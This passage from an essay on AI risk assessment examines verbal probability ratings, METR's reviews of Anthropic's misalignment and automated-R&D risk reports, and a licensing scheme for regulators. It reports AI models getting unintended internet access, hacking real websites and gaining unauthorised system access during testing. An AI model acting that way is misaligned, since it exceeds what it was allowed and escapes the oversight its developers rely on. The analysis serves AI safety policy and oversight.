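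Changes smaller than one category are even harder to show. In an earlier document from 2026, Anthropic gave an overall rating that began "Very low, but higher than for" previous models. The company had to add the comparison because the risk had risen but stayed within the same category.

Verbal likelihoods are also hard to multiply. In Anthropic's argument, the risk from each type of misalignment is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and considers it "somewhat likely" that it would mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm.

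Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another takes them to mean 10% and 55%. The expected harm, as a share of a full catastrophe, is then

first reader: 1% × 20% = 0.2%

second reader: 10% × 45% = 4.5%

Both readers accept the whole argument, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20. For a $1,000 million harm, the first reader would reject the $20 million safeguard and the second would buy it. The percentages are invented, but the median volunteer in Budescu's climate study took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, so the second reader isn't an extreme case.

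### METR's reviews

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In May 2026 it examined the company's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the February evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

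In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

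The best estimate here is low, but the upper probability is high. A company that acts on its best estimate could carry on as before, while a company with a cannot-rule-out rule would need more safeguards. A rating of "low" describes the best estimate but leaves out the disagreement about the upper end.

The rating also doesn't show why the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. This matters for the next model because a good safeguard may still work on a somewhat more capable successor, but limited capabilities stop reducing the risk once a successor gains the capabilities that earlier models lacked.

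Any upper bound calculated from a record of no incidents assumes that someone would have noticed any that occurred. It is fair to question whether Anthropic would. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which, by his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

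In November METR returned to automated research with much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had applied the 2025 wording to this threshold, that plausibility would probably have been enough to require stronger protections, because the company could hardly have shown that the models were far below the threshold.

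Outsiders can't easily judge how wide the range should be. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

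### Decisions that followed

No known public document attributes a decision about a model to the gap between METR's best guess and what it could rule out. METR's reviews in the spring did lead to expected changes in the text of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic chose not to release Model 2, an internal model more capable than its strongest released one. But Mowshowitz suggests several plausible reasons, including that the company may have specialised the model for internal work, and Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly.

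The better-documented changes followed incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, seven weeks before METR's October review, describes changes the company made after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents.

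An incident raises the lower end of a range, whereas the ASL-3 decision was based on the upper end. Companies seem to have acted on the upper end when a written rule made unresolved doubt enough reason to act. Without such a rule, they have acted after an incident.

No AI developer or regulator is publicly known to have released, delayed or restricted a model on the basis of a numerical interval for the probability of harm. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent come closest, but they used a non-numerical upper bound.

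Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives reasons to doubt that companies could readily publish such intervals. She argues that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound confidently even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become far more capable. She also finds companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. A numerical range would be more precise, but if the evidence behind it stayed secret, outsiders would still have to trust the judgement that produced it. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence.

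### Putting sets into the pass rule

Some researchers would build bounds or sets into the test that a model has to pass, as in the certification scheme of *Bounding the Black Box*. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) address the separate problem that developers know more about their models than regulators do and can arrange to look compliant.

In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the developer can earn, depending on test results. The regulator wants a menu that lets every compliant developer, but no non-compliant one, expect to earn more than the fee. Non-compliant developers would then choose not to enter.

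Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the rule is that fewer than 5% of test conversations may end in a failure of any kind. The regulator could offer a licence that lets the developer earn $10.53 million if a randomly chosen test conversation succeeds and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model fails 8% of the time expects to earn about $9.7 million, so it would expect to lose money by entering. One whose model fails 2% of the time expects to earn about $10.3 million. A real regulator would use many conversations to widen the gap between the two.

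Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test distributions is closed and convex (a credal set). As for Levi, convexity means that any mixture of two members is also a member. A single limit on total failures satisfies this condition, but a checklist often doesn't. For example, if each conversation can end in a privacy failure, in dangerous advice or in neither, a checklist that requires each kind of failure to stay below 5% doesn't satisfy it.

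| Model | Privacy failures | Dangerous advice | Passes the checklist? | Total failures below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 8% | 0% | No | No |
| H | 0% | 8% | No | No |
| Half of users get G, half get H | 4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| K | 2% | 2% | Yes | Yes |

A developer with two failing models, G and H, can pass the checklist by assigning users to them at random. No menu can fix this, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of those from G and H. If the mixture can recover the fee, at least one of the failing models can too. A regulator that shuts out both G and H therefore also shuts out any honest single model with failure rates of 4% and 4%.

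The cautious solution is to extend the non-compliant set until it is convex. In this example, that replaces the checklist with the limit on total failures, which K passes and the 4% and 4% models don't. The regulator keeps out every non-compliant developer but loses some compliant ones.

One could object that the mixture does no harm, because its users as a whole do face failure rates of 4% and 4%. This objection is reasonable if the regulator cares about averages, but less so if G's privacy failures affect people who never agreed to a random choice between two bad models.

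The EU Code has the form of a checklist, because a developer must find both each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. The theorem therefore suggests that a regulator who turned the Code's criteria into test thresholds might not be able to enforce them perfectly through a menu of licences. The Code has no such menu, though, and relies on developers' own assessments.

The scheme has a more basic limitation for a hazard that has never occurred. Its credal set contains distributions of test results that break a rule, while the running example's contains probabilities of a future harm. Licences depend only on test results, so if a model with a dangerous capability behaved in every test like a model without it, both would get the same licence. The company's range for the harm would still run from 0.1% to 10%.
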